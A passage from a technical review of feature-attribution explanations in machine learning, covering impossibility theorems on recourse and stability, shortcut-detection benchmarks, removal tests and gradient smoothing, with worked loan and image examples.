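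Worst-case proofs are little help with Item 10, which concerns the failures that are plausible in the study's own setting. They establish that a misleading model exists for a given score, but not that anyone has trained one or how often real models behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, but any average depends on how common one assumes each kind of model to be. If a lender guaranteed that more debt never lowers its model's risk score, readers would not be misled about the direction of debt's effect, but they would know the direction from the guarantee rather than from the feature score.

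## Proofs about when explanations can be stable

Researchers have proved that two forms of explanation stability can each conflict with something else people want from an explanation, even when the software computes everything exactly. Most people would expect two nearly identical applicants to get nearly identical explanations, and they would expect an explanation to still hold after a routine retraining of the model on the same data.

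### Advice that has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, studied feature scores that are meant to provide recourse. They read the scores as a direction, so a positive score advises the person to raise a feature and a negative score advises them to lower it. Suppose a person at $x$ can move by at most a distance $\delta$. The scores $\varphi(x)$ are "recourse sensitive" if

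$$\varphi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0$$

where $y$ is an input within reach that gives a good enough outcome. This is a lenient requirement. Only the direction of the scores matters, any direction that works will do, and if nothing within reach would help, the scores can be anything. The stability requirement is lenient too. The scores must be continuous, meaning that they never jump as $x$ changes, but they may change quickly.

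Their main example is an automated check of profile photos. The idea came from van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch railway card, when he could not work out why his photo had been rejected. In a simplified version, $x$ is the brightness of the person minus the brightness of the background. The check rejects photos with $|x|$ below 1 for having too little contrast, and an applicant can change $x$ by at most 1.

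An applicant at 0.1 can reach 1 by moving up 0.9, but would have to move down 1.1 to reach −1, which is too far. Her score must therefore be positive. Similarly, an applicant at −0.1 must have a negative score. A continuous score that is negative just below 0 and positive just above it has to equal 0 at 0. But an applicant at exactly 0 could succeed by moving 1 in either direction, and a score of 0 means the advice is to do nothing. Therefore, no method with a continuous score can give useful advice to every applicant here.

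The conflict arises when people can move at least 1 but less than 2. If they can move only 0.5, nobody between −0.5 and 0.5 can get accepted, so the score can pass through 0 among people whom no advice would help. If they can move 2, the method can give everyone the same advice, to move up. Fokkema and colleagues also give an exact condition for models with one feature. Leaving aside people who already have the outcome they want, a continuous method exists only if the rest can be divided into a group advised to move up and a group advised to move down, with the two groups never bordering each other.

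Fokkema and colleagues prove that with more features, for nearly any definition of a good enough outcome based on the model's output, there is a continuous model for which the two requirements are incompatible. Unlike the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, this one does not require the scores to add up to a particular total. It also covers counterfactual explanations, since the difference between the counterfactual and the original input is a list of scores. The theorem doesn't apply to every model, but a function as simple as $x^2$ is enough to cause the conflict if the user wants to raise the output. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem to arise in most models that people use in practice.

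They ran several methods on a photo check of this kind. In one rejected picture, the person and the background were equally bright. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, gave every pixel a score of 0. SHAP gave all pixels the same tiny negative score. LIME, when given the locations of the person's pixels, gave all pixels a large positive score. This suggests brightening the whole picture, but doing so evenly would not change the contrast. Darkening the background would have made the picture pass, but none of the methods indicated this.

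Counterfactual explanations have the opposite problem. They always provide recourse when it is available, but a small change in the input can change them abruptly. In the loan model, an applicant at (2.5, 2) has very high debt and many missed payments. The nearest accepted points are (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5), both about 2.06 away. If she had slightly more debt, her nearest counterfactual would mainly involve fewer missed payments, but if she had slightly more missed payments, it would mainly involve less debt.

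The lender could avoid this jump by always advising people to cut only their debt, provided they can cut it enough. This applicant would have to cut hers by 2.1. A jump in the nearest counterfactual therefore doesn't prove that every method must produce one.

### Ways round the conflict

One option is to use a simpler model. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual never jumps if the accepted region is convex, meaning that everyone on the straight line between any two accepted applicants is also accepted. Few complex models would meet this condition. The loan model does not, since (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5) both score 2 but the point halfway between them scores about 3.1.

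Another is to explain the decision using a more abstract feature. "Increase the contrast" is correct advice for everyone whose photo was rejected, and it doesn't jump at 0. However, users then have to work out whether to make the background lighter or darker.

The method could also return several explanations. If applicants can change $x$ by 1.5, the method can give everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 both directions as options, and close neighbours always share at least one option. If applicants can change $x$ by only 1, those at −0.01 and 0.01 still get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues only sketch this idea, and it needs a new definition of stability for sets of explanations.

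A lender could also accept the jumps. Applicants exactly at a jump are usually very rare, but everybody near one has a neighbour who gets quite different advice. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come first when it conflicts with stability. This seems right, since useless advice harms an applicant more than learning that a similar person was told something else.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

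In an example from the first section, the models $x_1+2x_1x_2$ and $x_2+2x_1x_2$ fit a lender's data equally well. For every customer, debt has the higher Shapley value in one model, and missed payments have the higher value in the other.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance. They consider three properties:

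- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients, which means that the scores add up.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce two models that order the features in opposite ways. Suppose one model relies more on debt and the other relies more on missed payments. A complete ranking must put one of these features first. A stable ranking that puts debt first must do so for both models, so it is not faithful to the model that relies more on missed payments. Likewise, a stable ranking that puts missed payments first is not faithful to the other model.

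Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The core theorem assumes only that the two opposing models exist, which they call the Rashomon property. They also verified the rest of their framework in Lean, 305 theorems and lemmas in total, and in the process found two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. This check shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real models.

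That matters for their numerical results, which depend on further assumptions. One of these results is about gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If two features are strongly correlated, whichever the trees use first leaves less for the other to explain. Caraker and colleagues assume that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it, and that the splits follow a particular pattern. They derive that the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much importance as the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3. The ratios they measured ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

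### How often rankings flip

A ranking of features can be stable even when the features are strongly correlated. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted models on a well-known breast cancer dataset and counted how often two models ranked a pair of features in opposite orders. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important than the other.

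It is less clear how different the features must be. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, two features whose true effects differed by 0.2 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. In another simulation in the same paper, with the same correlation, two features with effects of 1.1 and 0.9 never swapped places, although their effects also differed by 0.2.

Explanations of neural networks were less stable than those of boosted trees on the breast cancer data, with 87% of pairs swapping in more than a tenth of comparisons, against 37% for the trees. Part of this instability could have been noise in Kernel SHAP, which the researchers used for the networks. To check, they explained a single network 20 times with different background samples. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from retraining.

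They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They estimate that the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at their 10% threshold, so the true share may be higher. But their experiments usually changed the test cases along with the model, which can cause swaps unrelated to retraining. On the breast cancer data, 162 of 435 pairs were unstable when the test cases changed and 102 when they stayed the same. If the survey also changed the test cases, the 68% may be too high. An unstable dataset can also have many stable pairs, as the breast cancer data did.

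### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie when the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, it reduced swaps from 18.7% to 3.7%. Recalculating SHAP on resampled data without retraining the model made no difference.

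The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. To keep the chance of putting them in the wrong order below about 5%, one needs

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, where $\Delta$ is the average gap in importance between the two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from one training run to the next. If $\sigma$ is twice $\Delta$, 11 models are enough. For the two measures of tumour size, the formula gives about 120.

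Caraker and colleagues report that this pair swapped in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models and in none between averages of 50. The second figure is probably an artefact, because they had trained only 50 models and every average of 50 would contain the same ones.

The averaged ranking describes what models trained in this way tend to rely on, but a refused applicant wants to know about the particular model the lender used. If that model relies mostly on debt, telling her that debt and missed payments are tied would be stable but wrong. It might also fall short of the GDPR, since the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure actually applied to her data. Caraker and colleagues recommend that people debugging a particular model report its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

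Whether instability is a fault depends on what the reader takes the ranking to mean. If two models use different features, their explanations should differ. But someone may read the ranking as a fact about borrowers or tumours, when it depends partly on a random seed. Reporting the features as tied would mislead that reader less.

Caraker and colleagues argue that their theorem also applies to the conditional version of SHAP when two features have equal effects and play the same causal role. But if the features are always identical, the conditional version gives them equal scores in every model, as in the previous section's example, where both scored 0.25, so no two models rank them in opposite orders. The theorem could apply only when the correlation is less than perfect. Their experiment, as they acknowledge, used the interventional version from the SHAP software, so it doesn't show how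 unstable the conditional version is in practice.

### How much an explanation rules out

An explanation can also be stable because it is empty. A method that gave every applicant the scores 1 and 1 would never change, whatever the lender did to the model. The definition of an informative explanation by Günther and colleagues, which the previous section gave in words, excludes such cases. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that the reader considers possible, $f$ the actual model, and $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$ its explanation at the input $x_0$. Then

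$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

are the models still possible after the reader sees the prediction, and after she also sees the explanation. The explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$, where $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity:

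$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Bigr]$$

Here the $x_i$ are $n$ random inputs, and a coin toss sets each $\sigma_i$ to +1 or −1. The formula measures how well the best-fitting model in the set matches random labels.

Suppose the reader knows that the model is $-x$, $0$ or $x$, and there is a single test input, $x=1$. The best match is $x$ if the coin gives +1 and $-x$ if it gives −1. Either way it contributes 1, so the complexity is 1. Now she learns that the gradient at 0 is 1. Only the model $x$ remains, and it contributes 1 or −1 with equal odds. The complexity falls to 0, so the gradient was informative.

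If each model may also have a tiny wiggle around 0, the gradient there can take any value without affecting the output at 1. After learning that the gradient is 1, she still can't tell whether the output at 1 is −1, 0 or 1, so the complexity stays at 1. The proof for differentiable functions works the same way. One can always bend a function near $x_0$ to give it the required gradient, in an area so small it contains none of the test inputs.

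Counterfactuals can fail for a similar reason. Software usually searches for a nearby input with a different outcome but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest. Such a counterfactual specifies the outcome at only one other point, and a function can match it there with a very narrow bump. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest is more informative, because all closer inputs must have the same outcome as the original.

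SHAP uses the model's outputs over a wider area, so its failure is more surprising. For the applicant at (1,1), the interventional scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who have exactly her debt or exactly her missed payments. If both features can take any value, other applicants will almost never match her exactly on either. A deep enough decision tree can give the few exact matches whatever outputs produce the required scores, and treat everyone else quite differently. A shallow tree has too few branches to do this.

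### What makes explanations informative again

Gradients become informative if the reader knows that the model is smooth. Suppose its slope always lies between −1 and 1 and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of $x$. If the output is 0 at $x=0$ and the slope there is 1, the output at $x=1$ must lie between 0.75 and 1. Before the explanation, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1, so the complexity falls from 1 to 0.125. Knowing only the limits on the slope would not be enough, because the model could still bend sharply next to 0. Counterfactuals, however, become informative once the reader knows a limit on how fast the output can change.

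Alternatively, the explanation itself can come with a guarantee of local stability. This means that for any two inputs $x$ and $y$ within a distance $r$ of $x_0$,

$$\|\mathcal E(f,x)-\mathcal E(f,y)\|\le\delta\,\|x-y\|$$

where $\delta$ now limits how fast the explanation can change. For gradients, this limits how sharply the model can bend near $x_0$. In the example, a guarantee with $r=1$ and $\delta=0.5$ gives the same range of 0.75 to 1, even if the model could bend freely elsewhere. The guarantee has to cover every input in the neighbourhood. Comparing the explanations of a few similar applicants, as experiments do, can't establish it, because the model might bend between them.

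The definition has two weaknesses. It counts any fall in complexity, however small, so an "informative" explanation may still reveal very little. Günther and colleagues also conjecture that only simple models have useful explanations at every input, but their results depend on what the reader knows about the model. If a lender uses a simple linear model but an applicant knows only that it is differentiable, its gradient is uninformative to her. Telling her that the model is linear would help her more than a better explanation method.

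### What each result assumes and forbids

| Result | What changes | What it assumes | What it forbids | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fokkema and colleagues | The input | Neighbouring people need opposite advice | Scores that always provide recourse and never jump | Several explanations, abstract features or a convex accepted region |
| Caraker and colleagues | The training run | Training can produce models that rank two features in opposite orders | A ranking that is faithful to every model, stable and without ties | An average over retrained models, with ties |
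| Günther and colleagues | Nothing; the reader sees one explanation of one model | The reader considers a very flexible set of models possible | Informative gradients, SHAP values or ordinary counterfactuals | Known limits on the model, or a guarantee of local stability |

Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. The function $x^2$ is very smooth and its gradient, $2x$, changes steadily, so the gradient is both stable and informative to a reader who knows these limits. But at $x=0$ the gradient is 0, which doesn't help someone who wants to raise the output, even though moving either way would raise it. Averaging over retrained models wouldn't help that person either if the models all learned the same curve.

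## Tests of explanation methods against known answers

Proofs show that feature scores can mislead, but not how often they do in practice. To measure that, researchers need cases where they know what a correct explanation would contain. They rarely know this for a real model, so they alter the model or the data until they know at least part of the answer. The table shows how the main test designs would work on the loan model.

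| Test | On the loan model | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble the weights | Replace the numbers 1 and 2 in $x_1+2x_1x_2$ with random ones and explain the applicant again | Whether the explanation depends on the model at all |
| Plant a shortcut | Add a branch code that gives away the outcome to the training data, then train a new model | Whether the explanation finds a feature that the model must be using |
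| Generate the data | Invent applicants whose risk follows the formula, and add irrelevant features | Whether the scores go to the features that matter in the data |
| Remove the top features | Set debt to 0, which lowers the score from 3 to 0 | Whether features with high scores affect the output |

### Scrambling the weights

Much of this work concerns saliency maps, which show feature attributions for an image by marking the important pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed maps for trained image classifiers, then recomputed them as they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. They also compared maps from models trained on correct labels with maps from models trained on randomly shuffled labels. If a method's maps stay the same in either test, they can't be explaining what the model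 learned.

Gradient maps changed a lot when the network's weights were scrambled, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer to highlight whole regions. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using a model. With Integrated Gradients, the bird in a photo was still visible after much of the scrambling, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after fell to about zero.

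Later papers disputed the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a typical test image contains a single object, so even a random network may produce a map that highlights it. They built tasks in which each image had two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained model and both objects for the untrained one.

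In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that a method that outputs pure noise gets nearly the best possible score on the scrambling test, because two noise maps are never alike. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so the map should still leave the grass unmarked. When they covered parts of the images and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking in the scrambling test.

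Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, and *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies it to a weather model, treats it the same way. The test seems necessary only for tasks where a random network should give a different map. On those tasks, an unchanged map is a serious warning, but a bigger change doesn't mean the method is better.

### Planting a shortcut

A model trained on images with a watermark added to one class may ignore the watermark and rely on the objects in the pictures. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) solved this by first assigning the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted them. They then altered every picture in one class, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change of brightness. A model that predicts the new labels accurately must be using the alteration.

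They trained 100 such models on bird photos, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these accurate models, a correct map should put almost all its attribution in the altered area. SHAP did best of the five methods, but it put an average of only 69% there when the area covered 40% of the image. The methods were often worse at explaining predictions for the unmarked class, where the evidence is the absence of a watermark.

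The same researchers altered beer reviews so that only the words "a" and "the" revealed the label. Some people read a language model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text, as an explanation. Here the weights would have revealed almost nothing, because "a" and "the" received 8.6% of the attention and made up 7.9% of the text. But nearly all the rationale models, which first select a few words and then predict from those alone, selected the right words.

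In these tests, the researchers knew where to look, but in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered an engineer who doesn't. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a model to classify bone age. They counted a model as relying on the tag only if adding it to other X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

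Each map's score measured its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. For a model that relied on the tag, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on X-rays with the tag. But they still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for a model that ignored the tag, so an engineer could easily have concluded wrongly that this model relied on it too. Guided Backpropagation scored highest for both models. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on a blurred background.

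On X-rays without the tag, three of the methods gave quite different maps for the defective and the sound model, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. This difference would be little help to an engineer who has no sound model to compare with the defective one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post hoc methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

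The false alarms raise the possibility that a map marks a tag because the tag is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this in February 2026 with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the data:

- **Confounded:** a pale, translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- **Balanced:** the watermark on half of each
- **No watermark**

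For each version, they trained small convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The models trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on confounded test data but 0.79 on balanced data.

The researchers then explained each model's predictions on the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output through the layers. For each resulting map of pixel importance, they divided the average in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture.

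This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever data the model had learned from. Across all three versions, whether the test picture had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. The next table covers only the models trained on confounded or balanced data.

| Method | Variation explained by the watermark's presence in the test picture | Variation explained by whether it predicted the label in training |
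|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |

An engineer who saw the watermark highlighted could therefore conclude very little about whether the model had learned the shortcut. The ratio was even higher for models trained only on pictures without watermarks. The explanations may be partly faithful here, since watermarks made those models slightly less accurate. The balanced models are a better comparison, because they performed about equally well on pictures with and without watermarks.

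Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 meant white instead of black. The pictures and the models' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it. So did Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced models. The default baseline of zero can explain much of the change in Integrated Gradients, because reversing the scale turns the baseline from black to white, and pixels that match the baseline get a score of 0. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its sharp edges.

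In another experiment, the researchers made pictures of animals and vehicles lighter or darker. All the methods except Deconvolution gave lightness more importance in lighter pictures, whether or not lightness had predicted the label in training.

The study is limited because it used one type of network with default settings and ignored the signs of the scores. Signed scores might separate the models better, since only a model that had learned the shortcut has reason to treat the watermark as evidence for "dog". But many people use default settings and look at unsigned maps, and the result gives them a strong reason not to treat a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut.

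### Suppressor variables

A model may also predict better by using a feature that doesn't predict the label on its own. The balanced models, for example, might have learned to subtract the watermark to detect the animal underneath. Such a feature is a suppressor variable, like the weight of the clothes in the earlier body-weight example.

Suppose the label depends on a signal $z$, and $d$ is unrelated noise. The model sees two features:

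$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The best model is $x_1-x_2$, which recovers $z$ exactly. If $z=1$ and $d=3$, then $x_1=4$, $x_2=3$ and the output is 1. With a baseline of (0,0), Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give 4 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$. The score for $x_2$ is three times the output in magnitude, although $x_2$ alone cannot be used to predict the label.

The scores are faithful, because the model does subtract $x_2$. But an engineer who mistook $x_2$ for a shortcut and deleted it would make the model worse. One safeguard is to check whether the feature is related to the label by itself. Clark and colleagues describe methods that combine such single-feature tests with the full model.

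### Removing the top-ranked features

Removal tests need no artificial data, so they work on any model. Researchers remove the highest-scoring features and measure how far the prediction or accuracy falls. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant that starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should recover quickly.

Removal tests do not catch the mistake about suppressors. Setting $x_2$ to 0 in the example changes the output from 1 to 4, which seems to confirm that $x_2$ is important. Clark and colleagues therefore reject them for judging whether a method can find shortcuts.

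Zhou and colleagues give another counterexample. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy or an unpaid court debt, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the refusal, so the test makes whichever feature is removed first look useless. The altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. *XU-RS* (2026) notes that the change in output may then reflect the model's response to a strange input rather than the feature's importance.

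Retraining the model after each removal avoids the strange inputs but creates a different problem. If debt and missed payments always rise together, a model retrained without debt can use missed payments instead and be just as accurate. The test then makes debt look unimportant, even if the original model used only debt. Retraining measures how much information the data lose when a feature is removed, which may have little to do with what the original model used.

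### A tabular benchmark from 2026

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features matter. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used such data to compare a new attribution method with established ones. Each dataset had 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. Five features determined the class in the linear task, and six did in the interaction task, mostly through products such as $x_0x_1$. The other features were noise. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the true importances, and the share of the total score that went to noise features.

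| Method | Linear: rank correlation | Linear: share on noise | Interaction: rank correlation | Interaction: share on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (the new method) | 0.71 | 6.6% | 0.53 | 40.2% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17.2% | 0.23 | 62.9% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16.0% | 0.47 | 49.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 24.5% | 0.43 | 52.6% |

LIME did well on the linear task, as expected of a method that fits a linear model. On the interaction task, it did little better than spreading the score evenly across all features, which would put 70% of the score on the 14 noise features.

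However, Katakam took the "true" importances from the formula behind the data, not from the networks being explained. On the interaction task, the network fitted the training data perfectly but was only 84% accurate on new cases, because Katakam had added random noise when generating the labels. The network must have memorised some of that noise. It may have used the irrelevant features to do so, in which case a faithful explanation would give those features some of the score. The new method keeps only the directions in which the model's output varies most across the training data, which may bring its scores closer to the formula without making them more faithful to the network. Katakam also scored only cases that the network had classified correctly.

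The benchmark also assumes one definition of importance. For the nonlinear tasks, Katakam calculated a feature's importance by multiplying its value by the gradient of the true formula, so the importance is zero wherever the formula is flat with respect to that feature. One formula contains $\sin(x_0)$, so the "true" importance of $x_0$ is zero at the peak near $x_0=1.57$, although the score there is 1 higher than at $x_0=0$.

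Katakam then ran a removal test with retraining on two real datasets, one on incomes and one on credit card defaults. The test scored each method by the area under the accuracy curve as up to half of the features were removed, with lower scores being better. Scores ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. Integrated Gradients scored best on one dataset and LIME on the other. Methods that differed widely on the artificial data were almost indistinguishable on real data, either because their average rankings were similar or because the test was too insensitive to separate them.

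### Word and position biases in text

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested six attribution methods on data that contained no useful information. They generated sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks, gave them random labels, and trained two language models on them, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each. They recorded which item each method ranked first. Over many sequences, an unbiased method should rank each position first about equally often.

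The bias score measures the distance from an even spread, from 0 for no bias to 1 for the most. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first position. Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 for ModernBERT, and LIME scored 0.07. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three artificial datasets and the same on the third, but on average it had more bias towards particular words or marks on all three.

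A model trained on random labels can still respond more to some positions than others, so part of the bias may accurately reflect the model. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so at least some of them must have added their own bias. Two common removal measures were close to 0 for every method and did not distinguish the plain gradient from the others.

The researchers also trained the models to recognise statements about causes, which the models did almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, and every sentence appeared equally often in each position. For BERT, the top-ranked word still came slightly too often from the last sentence. The biases were smaller than on the artificial data, at most 0.11 (for ModernBERT on causal texts). The results from random labels therefore probably overstate the bias in a model that has learned its task.

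### Shortcuts found in practice

Explanations have helped to expose real shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to examine models that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays but failed at new hospitals. They found that the models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these factors included left and right markers, other annotations and image borders. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts, so explanations could help find shortcuts that accuracy figures don't reveal.

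*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a GradCAM map that highlighted the letter "R" on a COVID-19 patient's X-ray. The letter normally marks the patient's right side. The paper suggests that hospitals may have placed it differently for COVID-19 patients, who often lay face down. This is plausible, but many maps highlight a bright letter on a dark background whether or not the model relies on it. Clark and colleagues did not test GradCAM, so it may be less prone to this. Researchers could check directly by erasing the letter and seeing whether the prediction changes.

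The same approach probably wouldn't find every shortcut. Markers and borders are visible and lie outside the lungs, so anyone who knows X-rays can see that they shouldn't matter. *Ensuring medical AI safety* mentions pneumonia models that had learned to recognise which hospital system took the scan. If a model does this from the overall look of the image, a map has no spot to highlight. A shortcut can also lie inside the relevant area. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-ray models but none in the accuracy of glaucoma models. It warns that a map may mark the correct region of the eye even though the model uses the wrong feature there.

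Adebayo and Muelly's team also had 200 people judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. People who weren't warned about possible shortcuts gave the defective model a median rating of 3 out of 5 with any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 without one. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only the group given TCAV explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought to name.

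Published cases also give a one-sided picture, because shortcuts that everyone missed go unreported. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier, more systematic searches that automatically grouped many maps to find recurring patterns nobody had specified. Such grouping would spare experts from looking through large sets of maps by hand, which *RoentMod* (2025) identifies as a drawback of the usual approach. But if the maps mostly reflect what stands out in the images, the groups will reflect that too.

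### From planted shortcuts to real models

A planted shortcut is usually a single, strong cue in a place the researchers chose, whereas a real model may combine many weak cues, some of them partly legitimate. There is little reason to trust a method with subtle cues if it misses an obvious planted one, but a method that finds the planted cue may still miss subtle ones. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous additions, such as artificial lesions in medical scans, can make methods look better than they are.

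The models in these tests are also mostly small by current standards, and none of the tests shows how often explanations of models in everyday use are wrong. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses fully synthetic data and models, says its settings may seem primitive compared with real ones, but describes them as a laboratory for examining methods before people rely on them.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers test an explanation method before using it on the model they care about, by training other models that are certain to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it. The results of Clark and colleagues suggest adding a control in which the same feature appears equally often in every class. If the method highlights the feature just as strongly there, developers can't use it to determine whether their real model relies on that feature.

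## Experiments on how explanations change with the input, the settings and the method

Researchers can test an explanation without knowing what a correct one would contain. They change something that seems unimportant, such as a random seed or a few pixels, and see how much the explanation changes. They have to interpret the result carefully, because sometimes the explanation should change.

### Curvature and smoothing

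An explanation can change a lot while the prediction hardly moves. Take the one-feature model

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(100x)$$

whose graph is a straight line with tiny ripples. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.031 raises the output by only about 0.03, but the slope, $1+\cos(100x)$, falls from 2 to 0. Someone who used gradients to explain the two predictions would conclude that the feature matters a lot at one point and not at all at the other.

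A model's curvature is the rate at which its gradient changes. If the curvature never exceeds $K$, the gradients at two inputs a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $Kd$. The value of $K$ is 100 for the rippled model and 2 for the loan model, so moving the input by 0.031 changes the loan model's gradient by at most 0.062.

Image classifiers can behave like the rippled model. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved gradually from a photo to a copy with so little added noise that the two look identical. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input many times and average the resulting gradients. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average for the rippled model is

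$$1+e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}\cos(100x)$$

| Noise $\sigma$ | Averaged slope at $x=0$ | Averaged slope at $x=0.031$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

With enough noise the two explanations agree, but neither shows the ripples any more. Whether this is an improvement depends on the size of the change the reader cares about. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.005 raises the output by 0.0098, which is close to the 0.01 predicted by the plain slope of 2 and about twice the 0.005 predicted by an averaged slope of 1. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by 0.095, which is close to the 0.1 predicted by the averaged slope and about half the 0.2 predicted by the plain slope.

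Adding too much noise makes the explanation reflect how the model behaves far from the input. The model $\min(x,\,0.5)$ from an earlier section is flat at $x=1$, but averaging its slope over noisy copies of that input with $\sigma=1$ gives 0.31, because about 31% of the copies fall below 0.5, where the slope is 1.

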